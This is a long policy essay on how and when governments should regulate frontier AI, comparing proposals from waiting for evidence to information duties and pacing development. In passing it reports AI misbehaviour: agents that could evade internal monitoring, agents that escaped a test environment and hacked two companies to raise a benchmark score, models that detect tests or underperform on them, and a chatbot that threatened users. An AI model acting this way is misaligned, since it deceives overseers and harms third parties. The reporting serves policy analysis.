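In October 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally. They found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model is trained by trial and reward. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every such run for its most capable models.

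The review depended on OpenAI's consent. A company with more to hide could refuse, so the public evidence comes disproportionately from companies willing to be criticised. Journalists have filled some of the gap. Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, describes how leading Democrats responded in November to Axios's reporting on safety alarms raised inside frontier companies. Such leaks are irregular, as they were at Facebook, and they reveal most about companies whose employees are willing to talk.

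The legal duties have so far produced less public information. Incident reports under SB 53 go to a state office and are exempt from public records requests, and the first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. A regulator can learn from confidential reports, but independent researchers cannot check its conclusions. Most of the important public findings since the veto therefore came from voluntary practice or government testing. If the companies had kept their results to themselves, the public would have learned much less in those two years.

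### Evidence that goes out of date

The economic models of waiting mostly treat a technology's harmfulness as a fixed fact that people gradually discover, but frontier AI has changed a great deal during the wait. In March 2026 a tester could have correctly reported that no model had beaten the UK institute's small test network, and that finding would have been out of date a month later.

Any reassurance based on what models cannot yet do may expire in the same way. Such evidence does not accumulate as it did for *E. coli* K-12, which stayed the same organism while researchers studied it. Researchers do become better at testing models and learn more about how models misbehave in general. Newsom's request for an analysis of the trajectory was therefore sensible, but a trajectory requires repeated measurement, which one expert report could not provide.

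### Whether the evidence changed the rules

The evidence changed several proposals in 2026. The June draft relied mainly on disclosure and audits, the July bill added emergency orders, and the Senate draft in September included a power to block models. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing AI systems because of the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Colvin (2026) reports in *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* that on 18 September Newsom ordered officials to speed up a California law on independent oversight and on "kill switches" for shutting systems down.

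The later versions may also have been partly a response to critics. The Institute for Law & AI had criticised the June draft for preempting too much state law and giving the federal government too little authority. The elections gave politicians another reason to act. In exit polls cited by Hickok and Rotenberg, more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

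After the hacks, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for more government oversight, but Colvin reports that Trump dismissed the warnings as a "HOAX". Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) published a letter in November complaining that the Senate was "acting too slowly". The evidence has influenced states, drafts and some executives, but it has not yet produced a binding federal rule, and an inability to describe the risk no longer explains why.

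### What has become hard to change

Publishing a model's weights is the hardest step in frontier AI to reverse. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model, copy it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall them. On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, as The Next Web reported in October. Even with that precaution, anyone now has permanent access to a model that is much better at hacking than the previous Kimi model, which scored 33 percent.

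It is easier to change the practice of publishing weights than to control a model whose weights are already public. Alibaba had released the weights of many earlier models, but it launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November without doing so. A rule could still govern future releases, though one country's rule would not bind developers elsewhere. Each month of delay therefore increases the number of models that no rule can control, but it does not make the next model harder to regulate.

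Many businesses and individuals depend on AI, but in much of the economy they don't yet depend on it heavily. Fortune reported in December 2026 that, according to Census Bureau surveys, a quarter of American businesses use AI. The share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. In a Gallup survey covering the third quarter, 53 percent of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. Most firms could probably do without a particular model for a while, though software developers would find it harder.

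Individual users can be more attached to a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. The users won a delay of about six months, which is a modest obstacle compared with railway gauge or third-party cookies, but OpenAI itself wanted the change. A regulator that tried to withdraw a popular model would face opposition from the company as well as its users.

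Investment has made some rules much harder to introduce but has had little effect on others. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion that year on capital projects, mostly data centres and their equipment, roughly 60 percent more than in 2025. This spending does little to obstruct a duty to test or report, because a data centre can run a tested model as easily as an untested one. But it makes limits on computing power or on the pace of development much more expensive, because such limits would leave equipment idle.

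The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent on 5 November 2026, two days after the elections. Reuters said the causes included fear that the Democrats' victory would slow data centre construction and doubts about financing and returns. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that the party planned legislation on both data centres and AI systems. A future government that wants to restrict the industry will have to consider the effect on share prices and pensions, which was a much smaller concern in 2023.

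Legal reliance is weaker so far. Congress has not promised AI companies that they will stay unregulated, and the Senate rejected the moratorium that came closest to such a promise. The EU's transition period for older models ends on a fixed date. A federal law that preempted state laws could create reliance later, particularly if it had no expiry date, because companies would build their compliance around a single set of rules.

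### Political money and its limits

The industry prepared early for the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light national rules. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta committed about $65 million to its own groups, which focus on state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports stronger safeguards.

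These sums are large for politics but tiny for the industry. The four companies planned capital spending for 2026 of about five thousand times what Leading the Future had raised. AI companies could afford to spend far more on politics, and Coate and Morris's mechanism suggests that they would if a proposed rule threatened the value of their data centres, making the campaign against it very different from the arguments over disclosure laws.

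The effect of this spending is hard to judge. Democrats who promise AI rules won both chambers, but the industry's groups support candidates in both parties, so the overall result does not show that the groups lost. The threat of spending against them may also lead candidates to avoid the subject, even if nobody spends the money. The weakening of SB 1047 and the RAISE Act is better evidence of industry influence, although some of the opposition to SB 1047 came from academics and members of Congress with their own doubts. Wansley's account of lock-in assumes that an industry organises to defeat rules, but AI companies are divided, and some are paying to promote them.

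### What companies can still change quickly

Developers can change a model much faster than carmakers or railways could change their products. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, within days of releasing it. OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring soon after outsiders found gaps, and Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations after the incidents it disclosed in October 2026. Companies also replace their leading models every few months, so a rule that applied only to new models would cover most use of the leading services within about a year, provided users moved to the new ones.

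A regulator could order a developer to fix a fault and get a new model within months, but neither of them could be sure that the fault was gone. Moonshot's retraining removed only part of its model's hacking ability. Alignment training is meant to make a model pursue the aims its developer intends, but Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in December 2026 that such training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Collingridge asked whether a mistake would be quick and cheap to discover as well as to undo, and frontier AI does much better on replacing a faulty model than on discovering the fault.

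California, New York and Illinois, three states with many technology firms or customers, have also passed rules despite opposition, which is further evidence that political entrenchment was incomplete. The 99 to 1 vote on the moratorium shows how little support there was in the Senate for blocking such state laws. All three states' laws mainly require companies to disclose information or submit to checks. No American legislature has yet imposed a binding limit on which frontier models a company may release, so nobody has tested whether the industry could defeat one.

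### If Newsom had signed the bill

SB 1047 would have produced its first incident reports in 2025, about a year before SB 53 did. Its definition of a safety incident was also broader in one important way, since it included autonomous model behaviour that increased the risk of critical harm even if no harm followed. Outside audits would have been compulsory from 2026. By the time of the incidents that summer, California would have had over a year of records and some experienced auditors. In the two-period example, this is an increase in q, and trained staff might have lowered e as well.

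The ban on unreasonably risky releases is harder to judge. Officials and courts would have had to decide what counted as unreasonable while tests were crude, and cautious developers might have held back models that turned out to be safe enough. Some might have stopped publishing weights, which would have reduced an irreversible risk but also limited a resource that many researchers use. Newsom was also partly right about size. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones on many reasoning tests and was trained with far less computing power than the bill's threshold. SB 1047 would not have covered it, and neither does SB 53.

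The information duties could have gone ahead without the ban. Newsom could not sign only part of the bill, but the legislature could have sent him a narrower one in 2024, much as it did a year later. The veto reduced the available evidence mainly by postponing duties that he later accepted.

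## Proposals for when to regulate frontier AI

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective rules, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts helped with the review, which by design makes no policy recommendations.

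Two of its findings suggest that waiting alone will not resolve the dilemma. Testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often detect that they are being tested or exploit loopholes in the tests. Most risk management was also still voluntary, although 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Proposals differ on what governments should do before the evidence is conclusive: rely on existing law, delay only far-reaching rules, make companies produce information, or slow development.

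### Relying on existing law

Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, think legislators are much more likely to act rashly than to wait too long. They argue that early statutes get the details wrong and then persist because businesses reorganise around them. A large state's mistakes can also spread to other states. California's flammability rule for furniture became a national standard in practice and spread the use of flame-retardant chemicals whose harm to health emerged only later.

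Dickinson and Frazier would rather leave most problems to the common law, the body of principles that judges develop case by case. For example, if a chatbot's developer keeps publishing a damaging statement it knows to be false, the victim can sue for defamation. Each ruling settles only the dispute at hand, and litigation brings out facts that no legislator could have anticipated. If a new risk exposes a real gap in the law, they would accept a narrow, temporary statute.

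*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the financial concept of a real option to regulation. A firm has a real option when it can make an investment later but doesn't have to. Rinehart argues that regulators hold a similar option and should count its value before they act. More than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents already bear on AI, so waiting does not leave it lawless. Rinehart accepts that waiting leaves companies with legal uncertainty, which is one reason large firms ask for federal rules.

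The comparison with finance leaves out the risk that a regulator may lose its option at any time, as the CFTC did with swaps. The owner of a financial option can normally count on being able to use it until it expires. Relying on courts has limits too, because they act mainly after someone has been hurt. They did extract good evidence about social media, but the states' settlement with Meta came 22 years after Facebook launched. The threat of damages also does little to deter a company from risking a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth. Rinehart holds that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. That is reasonable only if someone is looking for them and there is enough time to act between detection and disaster.

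Leicht makes a narrower argument in *A Moving Target*, written just after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025. Leicht thinks nobody knows enough to write a comprehensive law, because the technology keeps changing form. European legislators first wrote rules for particular uses of AI, then added rules for general-purpose models, with a threshold based on the computing power used in training. Developers then found large gains in letting a model compute for longer when it answers, which that threshold does not measure. Officials also cannot easily predict the next change, because the same chips can serve many approaches and effects on jobs or growth may show up too late.

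Leicht opposed the moratorium, supports transparency rules, and warns that it may be too late to act by the time officials are sure which kind of AI matters. He is therefore closer to those who want information duties now than to Dickinson and Frazier.

### A high bar for far-reaching rules

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, who later co-wrote the California report, and 16 others published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Its central claim, as quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), is that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". *A Path* sets four milestones: a classification of risks, research on how much AI adds to each risk, a classification of possible policies, and a blueprint matching policies to different conditions.

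The case for a high bar is that a far-reaching rule can itself be hard to undo. How much a model adds to a danger also matters, because restricting the model would achieve little if a criminal could already find the instructions it gives in a library.

The evidence needed to justify a rule depends on the size of the harm it would prevent as well as the rule's cost. A rule that costs 1 unit and would prevent a harm of 100 units is worth having on average if the probability of that harm exceeds 1 percent. Evidence for a probability of 2 percent would therefore be enough to justify the rule, even though it would look weak by scientific standards. Requiring strong evidence for every rule would exclude some worthwhile rules against rare disasters.

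Casper and colleagues also say the four milestones are too vague for anyone to tell when researchers have met them, and fear that opponents of regulation could use such arguments to delay it. They add that five of the 17 authors had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. The article should have disclosed them, but the affiliations do not refute its argument. The blueprint could be valuable if it committed officials to particular responses in advance. In practice, Bommasani's position is close to that of his critics, since the California report also recommended requirements to provide information.

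### Information duties first

Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is biased, so a government that relies on it will systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft patched the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. They can easily test whether a model insults a group of people, but subtler prejudice in its word associations is harder to detect and remove. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the 1986 disaster.

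Industry funding adds a further bias. Tobacco and fossil fuel interests, for example, called for more research in order to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". That is too strong, because a demand for proof can also be sincere and correct, as it was during the alarm over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

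Casper and colleagues then distinguish two kinds of rule, which roughly match the information duties and substantive rules of earlier sections. They argue that ignorance about a risk can justify postponing a substantive rule but is a reason to impose an information duty. They list 15 objectives for governments. Developers would register their models, have both staff and outsiders assess risks, monitor models after release, document their security and shutdown procedures, and report incidents. Governments would set up AI institutes and protect whistleblowers. Officials could adopt all of these measures without first deciding which dangers are real. By the paper's count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 objectives and the United States had fully adopted one, a government AI institute.

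They also address a problem that arose with social media, where litigation punished companies for studying their own products. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down dangers, because an opponent could later show the documents to a jury. If every developer has to document its risks, careful companies are no longer the only ones creating evidence that could be used against them. Courts could then compare a defendant's records with those of its competitors.

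In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend similar policies for different reasons. They assume that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows how, that a technology with military uses will eventually need government oversight, and that building the capacity for oversight takes years. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy rules for now but start collecting information, hiring experts, testing models and helping companies protect their secrets. "Radical" refers to the effort and the budget. Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit, because they think even a 5 percent chance of making the transition go better would justify the cost.

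That reasoning could justify nearly any programme, so it doesn't help in choosing between them. The case for modest spending is much easier to make. Britain's AI Security Institute, which produced some of the best public evidence so far, has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart. Bullock (2026) adds that companies may benefit too, because a government that understands the technology can regulate more precisely if the public suddenly demands regulation.

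Some people fear that officials with new powers will look for excuses to use them. Casper and colleagues reply that if disclosure leads to stricter rules, it will be because the evidence persuaded someone. Winter and Bullock want elected officials to supervise the agencies. They leave wider emergency powers out of their plan because a government could use them against its opponents.

The opposite worry, that information will not lead to action, has more support from history. The near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management was public, and Congress restricted the regulator anyway. Winter and Bullock would regulate once the need becomes clear, but do not say what would make it clear. They published in April 2026, before that summer's incidents. By June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* held that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient".

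### Slowing development itself

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare.

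A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of creating their successors. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the signatories wanted governments to prepare ways to slow development, not to slow it yet. This was also an argument from option value, because nobody yet has a dependable way to slow all the companies at once.

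Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the letter and soon went further. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models now so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies with employee-level access, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Under the plan, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and the government might be able to block training or releases.

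Amodei wants a law because companies cannot easily slow down alone. They face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each might prefer that all of them slow down but gains by carrying on whatever the others do. Consistent with this, Meta accepted stricter limits for teenagers only on condition that its rivals accept similar ones. A national law, however, binds only the companies within its jurisdiction. Winter and Bullock doubt that restrictions in democracies would lower the long-run risk, since research would continue in authoritarian countries. The employees asked for an international effort partly to address this problem, but no such agreement exists.

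A wait of 60 to 90 days is long enough for some useful work, such as the outside review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which took three weeks. But the wait is much too short to reveal slow effects on users. Its length also would not depend on what the tests found, whereas Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit adjusts as evidence comes in. The government would have to respond to the test results by using its power to block a model.

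David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of an Axios column. Regulatory capture is when an industry, or its strongest firms, shapes regulation for its own benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had made a related objection in September. Karpf agrees that the race between companies is dangerous but doesn't want Amodei to set the pace, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. But VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pleaded for strict limits on the same day as Anthropic.

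Whether the charge is fair depends on the details. If every developer has to wait equally long at the same level of capability, the leader keeps its lead, and the fixed cost of audits weighs most on small firms. In October Sacks objected to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written and that would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). He thought it would eventually catch start-ups far from the frontier. That is a good reason to let an independent agency set the threshold and raise it over time, but not to reject the wait. The biologists who asked for a pause in 1974 also had a stake in the outcome, and people judged their request on its merits.

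### Can governments always revise a rule?

In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue that people make regulations and can change them once they know more. They reject the choice between bad early rules and dangerous inaction because it assumes that governments get only one attempt. Their example of such a change is the European Commission's decision to revise the AI Act before it had fully come into force.

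If they were entirely right, the two sides would have little to argue about, because r and e would both be zero in the two-period example. Waiting would then have no option value and would not risk losing the power to act.

They are not entirely right, and they concede a few paragraphs later that rules are more likely to persist than to be revisited, because agreement is hard to reach and institutions prefer stability. They propose that regulators learn continuously and improve how they learn, which is sensible but leaves open who would have the authority to act on the lessons. NIH had a standing committee for this, while the EU needed a new law to loosen its rules on gene-edited plants. Congress is even slower, and Winter and Bullock note that only 27 of its bills became law in 2023. A rule on AI is therefore about as easy to revise as its drafters make it, and the AI Act's early revision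 shows only that governments can postpone a rule when powerful companies and a foreign government want them to.

### Incident reporting

Requiring developers to report incidents gives regulators evidence from real use that laboratory tests cannot fully replace. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of what AI researchers agree on, recommends that policymakers set up this kind of reporting. Reporting also takes little effort. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed, which covered test results and security, would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

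Deciding which incidents companies must report is hard. Regulators need to hear about near misses as well as actual harm, because near misses might warn them of problems, but they would get more reports than they could handle if companies reported every odd output. A company that monitors its models closely will also have more to report than one that barely monitors them, so a duty to report needs to come with a duty to monitor. Winter and Bullock would send sensitive details to a federal office, because most states lack the staff to protect or interpret them, and publish the rest. Outside researchers could then check only part of the evidence.

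### Outside testing

Testing can reveal a danger before anyone is harmed, but it is better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. A model that fails to break into a simulated network may be unable to, or it may have recognised the test and underperformed. The evaluators Amodei proposes placing inside the company could also examine training records and internal incidents, which are harder for a model to fake.

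Audits require access to trade secrets and scarce experts. Dickinson and Frazier warn that if a government demands audits without paying for people who can assess them, it gets only the appearance of oversight. They compare such audits with American environmental impact statements, which can cost $250,000 to $2 million each and have benefits that nobody has measured well. A developer that spends a billion dollars on AI can afford that, but a small one might be unable to.

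### Rules that take effect at a measured capability

A legislature can pass a rule now that applies only once a model reaches some level of ability, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. Legislators then vote before companies have as much to lose. In the two-period example, with q at 0.5 and e at 0.3, waiting costs 34.25, while a conditional rule that nobody could block later would cost 27.5. If a failed trigger does as much damage as a blocked bill, the conditional rule is better than waiting as long as the trigger fails less than 30 percent of the time.

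Leicht doubts that anyone can write a good trigger for regulation. A vague trigger, such as an expert panel's judgement, leaves companies unsure whether the rules apply to them, while a developer can avoid a precise one by making its model do badly on the relevant test. Legislators also get little credit for a law that does nothing at first. This political objection has weakened since 2025 because voters now care more about AI. The measurement problem remains, and using several tests and keeping some of them secret is probably the best partial solution.

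Many laws use computing power as a proxy for capability. Dickinson and Frazier object that ordinary models will soon cross any fixed threshold. Winter and Bullock worry about capable models that stay below it, such as DeepSeek's R1. The final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million, far below SB 1047's cost threshold. Both objections are correct, but they matter less for duties to provide information. Such a duty creates some unnecessary paperwork if it covers too many companies, as Casper and colleagues point out, while an overly broad ban on release deprives the public of useful products.

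### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a rule expire unless legislators renew it. Dickinson and Frazier favor such clauses because they put the burden of proof on those who want to keep the rule. They would add a sunrise clause, which delays a rule until the agency can enforce it, and a mandatory review of whether the rule worked. They do not expect American legislators to adopt any of this, since voters reward visible action more than patient revision.

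Expiry has a drawback they do not discuss. Opponents have to win a vote to end an ordinary rule, but they only have to prevent a vote to end one with a sunset clause. Suppose the early rule in the two-period example lapses after the first period. The regulator has accepted a loss of 10 to prevent an expected harm of 5, and then faces the same chance of obstruction as if it had waited. Its expected loss is always 5 higher than if it had waited, unless the rule has meanwhile produced evidence or trained staff. A sunset clause therefore suits an expensive restriction that might become permanent by accident. For a cheap reporting duty, a review that leaves the duty in force is better. Opponents can abuse a sunrise clause in a similar way, by denying the agency the money it needs to start the rule.

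### Temporary preemption of state law

Preemption would give developers a single set of rules. It would also prevent one big state from deciding for the whole country, as Dickinson and Frazier fear could happen. Winter and Bullock agree that the federal government should eventually take charge, but they want Congress to decide on its own rules before it overrides the states. They say the 2025 moratorium would have been the first time Congress preempted nearly all state regulation of a new technology before settling how to regulate it. Anthropic would accept preemption only alongside a federal safety law at least as strong as its own proposal.

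An expiry date makes preemption less risky, but states still lose the chance to learn from their own laws in the meantime. California, New York and Illinois have chosen different reporting deadlines and audit rules. If all three laws operate for a few years, officials can see which produces the most useful information. The comparison will be imperfect, since a developer builds one model for the whole country and may follow the strictest state's rules. A temporary measure can also lead to a lasting one, as the 1998 restriction on the CFTC did.

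### Disagreements about facts and about values

Much of the dispute is about how quickly evidence arrives. Dickinson and Frazier expect courts to learn from a steady stream of cases. Leicht thinks AI may have modest effects for months and then large ones all at once. Amodei believes progress has sped up sharply since about the summer of 2026. Regular testing could narrow this disagreement by showing how much time usually passes between a model's first success at a dangerous task in a laboratory and the first serious incident outside it.

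The two sides also have different harms in mind. People who mostly picture harms a court can compensate, such as a defamatory answer or a crashed car, tend to favour waiting, while those who picture things that can't be undone, such as the publication of model weights or an epidemic, tend to favour early rules. Each side may be right about its own examples. Existing law could handle the reversible harms while legislators concentrate on the irreversible ones.

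No amount of evidence would settle other disagreements. Delaying AI can lead to deaths if AI speeds up medicine, and Amodei writes that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. It is a moral question how many such deaths would be acceptable in exchange for a given reduction in the risk of catastrophe. What to presume when the risks are unknown is also a moral question. Winter and Bullock start from the observation that new technologies have usually done more good than harm, while supporters of a strict precautionary principle would make developers prove safety first.

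People also disagree about who should decide. Dickinson and Frazier value courts because they are insulated from politics, while Winter and Bullock want agencies that answer to elected officials. Neither arrangement gives a voice to most of the people who would bear the risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that its discussion leaves out much of the world, including an estimated 6.8 billion people who do not use generative AI.
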